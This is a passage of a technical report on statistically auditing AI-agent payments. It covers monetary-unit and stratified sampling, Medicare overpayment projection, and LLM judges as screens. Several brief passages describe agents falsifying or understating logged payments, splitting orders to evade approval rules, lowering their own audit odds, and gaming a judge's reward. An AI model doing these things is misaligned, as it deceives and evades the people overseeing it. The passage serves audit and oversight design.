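Attempts to make the bound less cautious can make it unreliable. One proposal ranks the taints from smallest to largest, so that the largest taint no longer gets the largest step. Pap and van Zuijlen show that if taints are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the resulting upper limit falls below the true error at least 95% of the time in large samples.

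They prefer a method that randomly counts each selected dollar as entirely right or entirely wrong, so a dollar with a taint of 50% has a 50% chance of being counted as wrong. This method has at least the stated confidence at every sample size, and for large samples it comes closer to that level than the Stringer bound does. But in the invented month, the limit would have an equal chance of being $3,956, which passes, or about $6,264, which fails, and few operators would accept failing an audit because of a random number.

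### Payments larger than the interval

Every payment in the invented month is smaller than the $1,319 interval. A larger payment would certainly contain a selected dollar, so the auditor should take any such payments out of the sample and check them all. Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, items that the auditor examines in full are likewise not part of the items subject to sampling. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) gives similar advice for extremely expensive claims.

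The auditor does not need to project errors from these large payments, because all of them have been examined. Suppose the month also contained a $5,000 order that should have cost $4,000. The auditor would add the $1,000 error to the upper limit for the sampled payments. Multiplying the order's 20% taint by the interval would give only $264, less than the actual error.

### What the standards require

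PCAOB rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. A footnote in AS 2315 lists "sampling with probability proportional to size" among the random methods but does not specify that size must be measured in money. The current sampling rules have applied since 1983, and the superseded version, PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, gives SAS No. 39, an earlier American auditing standard, as its main source.

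The international standard, ISA 530, is more explicit. XRB's edition, which conforms to it, allows the auditor to define the sampling unit as a monetary unit, and it names and describes monetary-unit sampling. It requires the auditor to obtain evidence that the population is complete.

In the invented month, the auditor chose a sample of 150 payments on the assumption that there would be no errors. Under ISA 530, if the projected error exceeds what the auditor expected when setting the sample size, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is unacceptable. An auditor could still read the PCAOB's rules as allowing the month to pass. In one of the board's examples, a projected error of $10,000 against a tolerable error of $50,000 may give reasonable assurance, and the month's $659 is an even smaller share of $3,956. But the example assumes an appropriate sample, and the size of an appropriate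 sample depends on the errors the auditor expects.

AS 2315 also allows a smaller sample when the auditor has other evidence. In its appendix, the overall risk of missing a material error is the product of the chances that each safeguard misses it. If the company's controls would miss such an error half the time and the auditor's other tests would miss it 30% of the time, the sample can miss it 33% of the time and the overall risk is still 5%. The factor then falls from 3.0 to 1.1, and the sample from 150 payments to 55. This assumes the risks are independent. If the controls, the other tests and the sample all rely on the same agent-written log, one false entry can make all three miss the same error, and the auditor should keep the larger sample.

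No major change to the sampling rules is imminent. The PCAOB has postponed the one pending amendment to AS 2315, to its paragraph on nonsampling risk, by a year along with a new quality control standard, as Bramwell (2025) reported in *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*. The British edition of the international standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), dates from September 2025. The New Zealand edition applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and its revisions result from changes to other standards, on matters such as fraud and going concern.

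The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues ISA 530. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) includes no separate revision of the standard, but in August the IAASB (2026) proposed revising three related standards, on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the board aims to finish the revisions in late 2027.

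The proposals on evidence matter most for batch records. Auditors now have to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, the new text would require them to evaluate its relevance and reliability. They would also have to obtain evidence that the information is reliable, by testing the controls over it or by other procedures. An auditor could then hardly accept an operator's list of agent payments as a sampling frame without testing it first.

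### What sampling by money misses

A sample drawn by money, like any sample of the records, can't include a payment that nobody recorded. It also gives an understated payment too small a chance of selection. Suppose an agent places a $150 order and records it at $1. A correct record would have about a 1 in 9 chance of selection, but the false one has a 1 in 1,319 chance, and a record of $0 would have no chance. Derks notes that the ordinary Stringer bound doesn't handle understatements even when the auditor finds them. To look for unrecorded or understated payments, the auditor should sample dollars from the sellers' invoices or the bank statement instead.

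Splitting a payment is a less effective way to hide it. An agent could avoid a rule that requires approval for orders above $100 by recording a $150 order as 15,000 one-cent calls. The calls together have the same chance of selection as the original order. But an auditor who selected one would see only one cent of the order, and might not recognize that the other calls were part of it.

Sampling by money leaves a bigger gap among genuine one-cent calls. They make up 98% of the payments but only 5% of the sample, or about seven of the 150 checks. Suppose 50 of these calls leaked customers' data. Together they cost 50 cents, so the chance of drawing any of them is about 1 in 2,600. If every payment were equally likely to be drawn, the chance would be about 1 in 134, which is still low but roughly 20 times higher.

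Even if the auditor drew a call that leaked data, the leak would not affect the calculation, because a call correctly recorded at one cent has a taint of zero whatever it did with the data. Sampling by money suits overcharges, duplicate payments and other harms that grow with the amount. For leaks, the auditor needs a separate definition of an error and a weight for each record that isn't based on money.

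### Weights other than money

The auditor can replace dollars with any measure known for every record before the draw. For leaks, a natural choice is the number of customer records a call returned. Suppose 980 of the 980,000 calls each returned 1,000 customer records, and the rest returned one each. A sample of 150 calls drawn by count would contain an average of 0.15 bulk calls. A sample of the same size, weighted by customer records returned, would contain about 75.

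An auditor concerned with other harms could use other weights. For actions that are hard to reverse, the auditor could give more weight to calls that delete files or change permissions than to calls that only read. For x402 channels, the limit the buyer signed may be a better weight than the amount the seller claimed, because the seller could have taken up to that limit. The auditor could also weight each record by a model's risk score, or divide the records into groups and sample each group separately.

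Money has an advantage over most of these weights because someone outside the agent's control usually checks it. A seller who receives $1 for a $150 order will complain. If an agent's log gives the wrong number of customer records, there may be nobody to complain, and an agent that writes its own weights can lower its chance of an audit. So the auditor should take weights from a server or gateway that the agent can't alter.

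No record should have a weight of zero. The auditor can ensure this by adding a fixed amount to every payment's weight. With an extra 20 cents per payment, the total weight of the invented month is $397,800, about half of it from the one-cent calls. The auditor then divides each error by the payment's new weight instead of its recorded amount. Keeping the upper limit on overstatement just below $3,956 now requires a sample of 302 payments with no errors, up from 150.

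The larger sample still contains about 114 orders, but it has about 156 calls instead of seven and takes an extra 12.7 hours of work. If the auditor finds no leaks in those calls, the upper limit on the share of leaking calls is about 1.9%, which still allows for nearly 19,000 leaking calls.

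## Grouping claims and projecting errors in Medicare audits

An auditor can sort payments into groups of similar payments (strata) instead of weighting them by amount, then sample each group separately and project the errors to the payments nobody checked. Auditors of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, have projected errors for decades. Private contractors check some of the claims that a hospital, doctor or equipment supplier has submitted, and the government can then demand repayment of the overpayment estimated for all of them. *Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2001), from the agency that runs Medicare (then called HCFA, now the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, or CMS), replaced guidelines dating from December 1975.

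Mondaq's *How OIG Used Data Analytics And Extrapolation* describes a September 2026 audit of Methodist Hospital in San Antonio by the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The auditors checked 100 claims, found that 27 broke Medicare's billing rules, and calculated a net overpayment of $256,926. From this they estimated that Medicare had overpaid at least $12.4 million, 48 times the amount found in the sample, on a list of claims worth $62 million. After the hospital objected, OIG dropped two disputed claims, and its recommended recovery fell by about $1 million. The recommendation is not yet a final demand.

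### How a contractor projects an overpayment

The rules come from CMS's program integrity manual, mainly the *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019). A 2003 law allows projection only if the provider has a "sustained or high level of payment error" or if attempts to educate the provider have failed. The 2019 guidance gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as an example of a high level. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) replaced that figure with a comparison to similar providers. Providers cannot appeal the finding that their error level was high enough.

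The contractor chooses a period and lists all the claims potentially under review, which CMS calls the universe. The contractor then builds the sampling frame from the universe, and may leave out claims that Medicare did not pay, claims already reviewed, and claims with too little information to assign to a sampling unit. The estimate covers only the claims in the frame. For agent payments, leaving out records with missing information would be risky, since those may be the ones that most need checking.

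Next the contractor draws the sample at random. A statistician must approve the method, and the contractor must record the software and the seed (the starting number for the random number generator) so that anyone can repeat the draw. Each claim must have a known chance of selection greater than zero, but the chances can differ between claims. CMS sets no minimum sample size.

Reviewers then compare each sampled claim with the medical records. They count an underpayment as a negative overpayment and treat a claim as improper if the provider does not supply the records.

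To project the results, the contractor multiplies the average overpayment in each group by the number of claims in that group and adds up the groups. In most situations, CMS tells the contractor to demand less than this estimate, using the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. With the usual normal approximation, that is

demand = estimate − 1.28 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. If the approximation holds, the demand will be below the true overpayment in about 90% of audits. CMS concedes that standard methods may not achieve 90% in every case. If the lower limit exceeds the total that Medicare paid, the contractor must reduce the demand to that total.

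Using the lower limit gives providers the benefit of the doubt. It also gives auditors a reason to make their estimates precise, because a less precise estimate recovers less money. The financial audits in the previous section used an upper limit because the auditor wanted to know how bad the records might be.

### Disputes over projections

Providers often challenge these demands. Infinity Home Care, a Florida company, sued in September 2025 over a demand for $34 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Home Health Company Sues Over Recoupment of Medicare Payments* (2025). A contractor had denied 72 of the company's claims and projected the result to more than two and a half years of claims. The demand equals about $472,000 per denied claim. The company alleges that the sampling and projection were inaccurate.

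RACmonitor's *When Extrapolations Were Being Vacated*, written from the perspective of the provider's expert, describes a case the provider won. The expert argued that the sampling units no longer had an equal and nonzero chance of selection. The decision found that the contractor had not followed the manual or used a statistically valid sample, so the projection was rejected.

Only part of that reasoning would be enough under the 2019 manual. Unequal chances of selection are acceptable if the contractor knows and accounts for them, but a claim with no chance of selection is a serious problem. CMS also tells providers that a breach of its instructions does not by itself invalidate a sample. They must show a statistical error that changes the amount owed.

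Challenges to Medicare audits can also fail in court. On 24 November 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a medical device supplier's challenge to $2.5 million in Medicare repayments. Ferrarin (2026) reports in *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand* that the supplier had not shown that the auditors' methodology violated its due process rights or the law.

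### The fight over Medicare Advantage

A larger dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans and Medicare pays them more for sicker members. Auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses that raised the payments. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes inspector-general audits that found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years.

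CMS (2023) adopted a rule to project the results of these audits, starting with payments for 2018, but did not commit to a sampling method. It also dropped an allowance called the fee-for-service adjuster. CRFB, a budget watchdog group, explains in *Court Blocks CMS Ability to Recover Overpayments from Medicare Advantage* that the adjuster uses the error rate in ordinary Medicare as a benchmark and penalizes plans only for errors above it.

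A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds in September 2025. Milliman, an actuarial firm, notes that the underlying dispute over projection remains unresolved. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* quotes the court's concern that insurers had relied on CMS's earlier position and could face enormous unforeseen costs. The government appealed, and three Fifth Circuit judges heard the case on 5 October 2026, according to *What CMS Audit Rule Means For Medicare Advantage Plans* (Fink, Rice and Karagodsky, 2026).

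CMS has since proposed the main provisions again. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) explains that the proposal, published on 19 November 2026, would let CMS project audit results for 2018 onward without the adjuster. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports CMS's estimate that the changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) predicts that the renewed dispute will cause further delay.

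The audits continue, and for 2020 payments CMS will sample 35, 50, 100 or 200 members from each plan, depending on the size of the plan's frame. A member can enter the frame only by ranking in the top quarter nationally on at least one model that predicts overpayment (Hamilton, 2026, *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions*). As of March, CMS had not decided whether to project the results. If it does, it should project them only to members in the frame, because the error rate among the riskiest quarter of members is little evidence of the rate among the rest.

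### Dividing 300 checks among three groups

CRFB explains that under the 2023 rule, CMS would sort plan members into tiers by risk, find the error rate in each tier and project it to that tier alone. An auditor can do the same with the invented month, which has three natural groups. The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how much they vary from payment to payment, could be $0.002 for API calls, $0.30 for data purchases and $20 for orders. To keep the example simple, the errors in each group average zero.

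If every check costs the same, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total error for a fixed number of checks. For group h, with N_h payments and a standard deviation of S_h, the number of checks is proportional to

N_h × S_h

| Group | Payments | Standard deviation | Payments × deviation | Checks out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | 980,000 | $0.002 | $1,960 | 21 |
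| Data purchases | 19,000 | $0.30 | $5,700 | 62 |
| Orders | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 | 217 |

With 300 payments drawn at random from the whole month, the standard error of the total is about $36,600. With this allocation, it falls to about $1,600. Simple random sampling would need about 157,500 checks to reach the same standard error, which would take more than 13,000 hours at five minutes each.

Because the errors in this example are roughly proportional to price, the allocation is close to the 15 calls, 58 data purchases and 228 orders that an auditor would expect from drawing 300 dollars at random. Neyman allocation can also handle a group of small payments with unusually variable errors, which selection by money would undersample.

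The smaller standard error could decide whether the company recovers anything. Suppose the sampled orders contain an average overcharge of $4, the data purchases an average of 5 cents, and the API calls none. The estimate for the month is

1,000 × $4 + 19,000 × $0.05 = $4,950

Medicare's formula would give a demand of about $2,900. Without the groups, the same estimate would have a lower limit far below zero, and the company could demand nothing. With the groups, the 95% upper limit is about $7,600, well above the $3,956 that the auditor was willing to tolerate, so the month would fail the audit even though the company could confidently claim back only about $2,900.

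An auditor who samples the groups at different rates must weight the results. Each sampled order represents 4.6 orders, and each sampled API call represents 46,667 calls. If 22 of the 217 sampled orders were wrong and everything else was correct, 7.3% of the sample would be wrong, but the weighted estimate for the month would be about 101 bad payments, or 0.01% of the total.

This allocation, like sampling by money, is a poor way to look for leaked data. Only 21 of the 300 checks are on API calls, so even if all 21 are clean, as many as 13% of the calls could still be bad.

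### Choosing groups for agent payments

Good groups put together payments that are likely to go wrong in the same way. For agents, an auditor could start with these:

| Group by | Error the payments might share |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | After an update, the agent misreads every invoice longer than a page |
| Tool | The purchasing tool places an order twice when the connection fails |
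| Counterparty | One seller overcharges, or uses an invoice layout that the agent misreads |
| Amount | A percentage fee is wrong, so the error grows with the price |
| Authority used | A standing permission lets the agent pay without asking anyone |

A program can read these fields exactly, so grouping by them is easier than grouping by similar text. Like the weights in the previous section, the fields should come from a record the agent cannot alter.

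Using all of them at once would create too many groups. Four versions, ten tools, fifty sellers, three price ranges and three kinds of authority make 18,000 combinations, and a sample of 300 would leave nearly all of them unchecked. The auditor also needs at least two checks in a group to estimate how much its errors vary. For the invented month, grouping by price range and model version would be a sensible start.

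A poor choice of groups usually wastes effort without biasing the estimate, as long as the auditor draws at random within each group and weights the results. If the auditor groups the payments by day of the week and the errors are unrelated to the day, the standard error stays near $36,600.

Wrong guesses about the standard deviations can also make the estimate much less precise. If the auditor assumes that errors on orders vary by only $0.30, as they do for data purchases, the formula assigns only 11 checks to orders, and the standard error rises from $1,600 to about $6,000. An even split of 100 checks per group would give a standard error of about $2,100, so it is a good fallback when the auditor has no reliable past data.

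If last month's sample of API calls had no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns those calls no checks. The audit would then miss any new problem in them, so every group needs a minimum number of checks.

Misfiled payments can distort the projected error more. Suppose an agent records a $150 order as a one-cent API call. The auditor has a 1 in 46,667 chance of drawing it, but if that happens, the error of nearly $150 projects to about $7 million, for a month with recorded spending of $197,800. As with other understated payments, the auditor should look for such orders in the sellers' invoices rather than rely on the sample.

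The worst mistake is to assume that similar payments are identical. An auditor who checks one payment from each group and approves the rest cannot measure how much payments vary within a group, and an agent that knows how payments are grouped could hide bad payments among good ones.

### Checking whole sessions

Medicare contractors may also sample claims in clusters, such as all of one patient's claims or all the claims from one day of treatment. Once a reviewer has opened a patient's file, that patient's other claims take less time to review. Similarly, an auditor can read the instructions and approvals in an agent session once and then check many payments against them.

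The savings have a drawback if payments in a session tend to go wrong together. Let m be the number of payments the auditor checks in each session and r the correlation between errors on two payments in the same session. If r is 0, payments in a session are no more alike than any others, and if r is 1, checking one payment tells the auditor everything about the rest.

If each payment's error has variance V (the square of its standard deviation), the variance of the sum for a session is

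mV + m(m − 1)rV

The second term appears because every payment is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing by mV, the variance without any correlation, gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose the invented month consists of 5,000 sessions of 200 payments each, with a correlation of 0.3 within sessions. The design effect for sampling whole sessions is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. If the auditor draws 15 sessions and checks all 3,000 payments in them, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 49 payments drawn individually.

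The auditor can do better by checking a few payments in many sessions. If it takes 30 minutes to understand a session and one minute to check each payment in it, the auditor could spend about 57 hours in any of these ways:

| Sessions drawn | Payments checked in each | Payments checked | Design effect | Equivalent individual draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 60.7 | 49 |
| 90 | 8 | 720 | 3.1 | 232 |
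| 111 | 1 | 111 | 1.0 | 111 |

Sampling eight payments per session is close to the best choice for these costs and this correlation. Whole sessions are still worth reading when the auditor is looking for a pattern that no single payment would reveal, such as an order split into many small calls.

### When an agent repeats the same error

Some companies argue that agents' correlated errors make sampling unreliable. MindBridge's *Why Sampling Breaks in Autonomous Finance* points out that one faulty prompt or model update can affect thousands of records at once, and a sample may miss them entirely. MindBridge promotes monitoring every transaction instead. Prove AI, which is developing auditing tools, argues that sampling arithmetic assumes errors occur independently.

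That is wrong for a random draw of single records. Prove AI's own example has 40,000 invoices, with three errors in a sample of 200. That 1.5% error rate projects to 600 bad invoices. If there really are 600, a random sample of 200 would contain three of them on average, whether they are scattered among all the vendors or come from a single one. The chance of missing all 600 is about 5% in both cases.

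The sample works because the random number generator picks invoices without regard to their errors, so the errors themselves don't need to be random. CMS makes this point about Medicare claims, which may be alike because they come from the same provider or period. The overpayments are fixed before the draw, even though nobody knows them yet.

As Prove AI correctly notes, an average can hide a cluster of errors. If all three bad invoices came from one vendor, the auditor should check the rest of that vendor's invoices right away, since studying the problem with a larger random sample would be slow. Prove AI also recommends looking at the share of invoices checked in each group, not only the overall share. If invoices from small vendors increase by 30% and the number checked stays the same, the share checked falls by 23% (the company says nearly a third).

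Correlation causes trouble when the auditor draws whole sessions but treats the payments as independent draws. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean payments drawn individually would put the upper limit on the rate of bad payments at 0.1%. If the 3,000 come from 15 sessions, the auditor has made only 15 random selections. If all 15 sessions are clean, the auditor can conclude only that no more than about 18% of sessions (900 sessions) contain a bad payment.

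It is also a mistake to apply an error rate measured before a model update to transactions made after it. Suppose an auditor samples 300 payments from October and finds no errors, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%. On 1 November, an update makes the agent send every order to the wrong seller. The 1% limit is still valid for October, but it doesn't cover November because the auditor hasn't sampled any payments from that month.

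An update partway through a month is easier to miss. If no payments are bad for 27 days and 10% are bad on the last three, the rate for the month is 1%. A random sample from the whole month will estimate that 1% correctly, but the operator needs to know about the 10%. CMS faces a similar problem when its coverage policy changes, and for some reviews it suggests defining the period by the date of service. An agent's auditor should group payments by model version and take a new sample after each update. If an agent has four versions in a month, putting an upper limit of 1% on each version's rate of bad payments would take about 1,200 clean checks in total, or 100 hours.

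### Making overcharging unprofitable

An audit can also discourage errors before they happen. For someone who cares only about money, cheating stops being worthwhile when

probability of being caught × penalty > gain

The penalty here includes any repayment. Suppose a seller charges $2 instead of $1 for all 19,000 data purchases in the invented month and gains $19,000. The auditor checks 62 of them and finds an overcharge in every one. The seller repays $62 if the auditor counts only the sampled overcharges, but $19,000 if the auditor projects them to all the purchases. Using the lower limit doesn't reduce the projected amount, because the sampled overcharges are all the same.

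Projection may still not be enough to deter the seller. If the company audits one month in five, the seller's expected repayment is $3,800, far less than the gain. To remove the profit, the total penalty would have to exceed $95,000, which means a fine of more than $76,000 on top of the repayment, or the loss of future business worth that much. Auditing every month would also remove the profit, but the seller would risk nothing by trying.

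Smaller schemes are harder to discourage because the lower limit favors the seller. If the seller overcharges on 3% of the purchases, it gains $570. A sample of 62 would contain about two overcharged purchases, and the lower limit would be about $60. There is a 15% chance that the sample would contain none.

Raising the penalty also carries risks. ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual* criticizes projections for sometimes being large enough to bankrupt a provider. Not every provider with errors is cheating. OIG attributed the errors at Methodist Hospital mainly to staff who did not follow existing procedures consistently. A large repayment may still persuade a hospital to train its staff better, but a fine of several times the error would be hard to justify for an honest mistake.

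For agent payments, the penalty has to fall on someone who can change the agent's behavior or the seller's prices. A company can withhold money from an established seller, but a seller that can abandon its wallet and open another has little to lose. The company could require a deposit from such a seller or delay part of each payment until the audit ends.

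## An AI screen over every record, corrected by a human sample

A language model can read all 1,000,000 payments in the invented month, a job that would take one person more than 83,000 hours. But it will get some of them wrong, and the auditor can't know how many unless people check a sample of its answers. The auditor therefore has to combine the model's judgments on every payment with human judgments on a small sample.

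*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this, developed with funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and named after a similar kind of election audit. A model scores every payment by estimating the share of its recorded amount that is wrong. People then check payments one at a time, and after each check the auditor calculates a range for the share of the total recorded amount that is wrong. The audit stops when the range is narrow enough, say 5 percentage points wide.

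### Betting against each possible answer

As in monetary-unit sampling, larger payments are more likely to come up, but the auditor draws only from the payments nobody has checked yet. Each check produces a number

Z_t = f × π / q

where f is the payment's taint, π is its share of the total money and q was its probability of selection. Dividing by q keeps large payments, which come up more often, from counting too much. With these probabilities, Z_t is simply the taint multiplied by the share of money that was still unchecked before the draw.

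Now take a claim, such as "60% of the money is wrong", and call that share m. Subtract the errors found so far, and the remainder, μ_t(m), is the error that must still be among the unchecked payments if the claim is true. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim at every check:

W_t(m) = W_(t−1)(m) × (1 + λ_t(m) × (Z_t − μ_t(m)))

W is the auditor's wealth and λ is the bet, which the auditor must choose before the draw. A negative λ increases W when payments turn out better than the claim implies, and a positive λ increases it when they turn out worse. No bet may be large enough to make W negative.

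Suppose a toy batch of $100 contains one $20 order and 40 data purchases at $2. The auditor bets −2.5 each time against the claim of 60%:

| Check | Payment drawn | Money unchecked before | Z | μ | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 order, correct | 100% | 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | $2 purchase, correct | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | $2 purchase that should have cost $1 | 78% | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.525 | 9.53 |
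| 4 | $2 purchase, correct | 76% | 0 | 0.59 | 2.475 | 23.59 |

The auditor rules out a claim once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20, so 60% is ruled out after four checks. A computer runs the same betting test for every other value on a fine grid, and the range consists of the values that have not been ruled out.

The four checks covered $26 and found $1 of error, so by simple arithmetic the total error must also be between $1 and $75. The method uses the tighter limit at each end. Here the range is from 1% to just under 60%, so the audit needs many more checks.

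The range stays valid however often the auditor looks at it because the bets against the true value are fair. If m is the true share, Z_t averages exactly μ_t(m), whatever the earlier checks found, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth reaches 20 at any check in the audit is at most 1 in 20. A conventional 95% interval doesn't keep its guarantee when the auditor looks at it repeatedly.

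Statisticians call these ranges a confidence sequence. The test in the section on sampling by money, which accepted a clean month after 149 checks, is a special case that bets against only one claim (2%) and always makes the largest bet that is safe. Both methods assume that an error can't exceed the recorded amount, so neither is suitable for a $150 order recorded at $1.

### Good scores and useless scores

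The model's scores help because they cover every payment, so the auditor knows the average score to expect from each draw. If a draw's score is much higher than that, the auditor has probably drawn an unusually bad payment and can discount the result.

Suppose the expected score is 0.10. The auditor draws a payment with a score of 0.60 and finds half of its amount wrong, so Z is about 0.5. A second payment has a score of 0.05 and is correct, so Z is 0. If the auditor subtracts 0.8 times each score's distance from the average, the two values become 0.10 and 0.04. These vary much less, so the wealth against false claims grows faster and the audit ends sooner.

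The adjustment can't bias the result, even if the scores are inaccurate, because the scores' differences from their average always average zero. The auditor sets the multiplier (0.8 here) from earlier checks alone. If the scores have been unrelated to the errors, the multiplier stays close to zero and the audit takes about as long as it would without a model.

An auditor can also use the scores to choose which payments to draw. Ideally, the auditor would draw each payment with a probability proportional to its actual error, and the closest available substitute for that error is the payment's amount times its score. This is risky because a payment with a score of zero would never be drawn. Shekhar and colleagues reserve the method for scores that are certain to be within a known percentage of the truth, and an auditor of a new agent won't have that guarantee.

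Their simulations used batches of 200 payments, with large payments averaging 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Either the large payments were 40% to 50% wrong and the small ones less than 1% wrong, or the reverse. The target was a range 5 points wide with 95% confidence, and the main comparison had 500 runs. Drawing payments by amount ended the audit sooner than drawing them with equal probability, which always required all 200 checks without the arithmetic limits. When the scores were 90% truth and 10% random noise, the adjustment saved many more checks, but the savings shrank as the share of noise rose.

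The researchers also used prices from a set of 21,616 house sales in King County as recorded amounts. The scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the errors in one test and 0.82 in another, and the scores with the higher correlation saved more checks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors were artificial. A model generated most of them from the features of each house, and a similar model predicted them from the same features. Real errors may depend on facts that aren't in the records. The batches were also far smaller than a month of agent payments.

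### The case for scoring everything

Some vendors argue that cheap models have made sampling unnecessary. Lacey makes this case in *The Tokenomics of Trust*, written for Splunk, which sells monitoring software. He says teams typically evaluate 10% of their AI traffic or less, because using a leading model as the judge costs nearly as much as running the agent. Splunk says its small judging models cost about 97% less, so a company could score everything. Lacey argues that a 10% sample will almost never include the rare run that matters.

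A random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including any given run, and a 65% chance of including at least one of ten given runs. He is right that sampling is a poor way to find a single disaster, though these odds are better than "almost never". A fast screen can also block a bad payment before it happens, which a later sample can't do.

But the argument depends on error rates, which Lacey doesn't give. Suppose 0.1% of the month's payments break a rule, and a model flags 80% of the bad payments (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the good ones (its specificity).

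| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payments | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good payments | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flag in 26 is right, but the screen still makes bad payments much faster to find. People could check all the flags in about 1,730 hours and find 800 bad payments, whereas finding 800 by random sampling would take nearly 67,000 hours.

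The number of flags is almost useless for judging whether anything went wrong, because a month without a single bad payment would still produce 20,000 flags, compared with 20,780 here. The screen also gives no sign of the 200 bad payments it missed. An auditor sampling the unflagged records would need to check about 14,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of those 200. Scoring every record removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the nonsampling risk remains.

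### How accurate current judges are

Recent tests on agents suggest that 98% specificity is often optimistic. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested an agent that books flights under 20 policies. A language model checked the four policies that required judgment, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labeled 208 cases and agreed almost perfectly. Out of 207 cases, the researchers found 42 violations and the model flagged 159. The model caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were right, and none of its flags for the confirmation policy were right.

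The team had used these verdicts as a reward to train another model to provoke violations. In one training run, flags under the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302, and a rule-based check confirmed none of them. A company that tunes its agent to avoid a judge's flags could instead get fewer flags but just as many violations.

Accuracy also varies with the type of violation. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, compared a judge with labels on 855 cases:

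| Type of violation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 98% | 88% | 39% |
| Authorization | 86% | 97% | 68% |
| Appropriateness | 75% | 99.6% | 80% |

With the confidentiality figures and a true rate of 0.1%, the judge would find nearly all the leaks in the invented month but also raise about 120,000 false alarms. Accuracy also varied with the source of the data. Across all types, 90% of flags were right on data from Enron, but only 47% on data from a synthetic registrar's office. A public test set such as *CompliBench* (2026), which has 318 dialogues from airlines, healthcare and insurance, can therefore help an auditor choose a judge but can't replace labels from the agent's own records.

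High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a judge can detect faults, since a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed this by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. When a fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that received only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of runs, depending on the fault. The judge received the same text for the correct versions of these runs, so it must have flagged them at the same rate. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct runs from the flag rate on faulty ones, which gives zero for these faults.

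Even a capable judge can't detect some violations from an agent's own records. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe an agent that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer at a colleague's request. One file has a harmless name but is restricted to HR and management, and only the company's other systems show the restriction. In a benchmark of such cases, a check that used content alone was 68.8% accurate, while one that could also look up who was allowed to see what was 93.0% accurate. Wu and Gong built both the cases and the lookup data, so a real company with outdated permissions should expect lower accuracy.

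### From a flag rate to a violation rate

If the auditor knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests converts the flag rate into an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false alarms that would occur if every record were good. The bottom line is the difference between the flag rates on bad and good records. If the judge flags 3% of the month's payments, then

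(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

or about 12,800 bad payments instead of 30,000. But a small mistake about the specificity changes the answer completely. If it is really 97%, the estimate is zero, and if it is 99%, the estimate is 2.5%.

Both error rates have to come from records people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty in those rates when calculating confidence intervals. The paper simulated a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels in each run. Intervals based on the judge's raw results almost never contained the true share of correct answers, except at a few values of that share. The corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time.

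The correction can give impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one film catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

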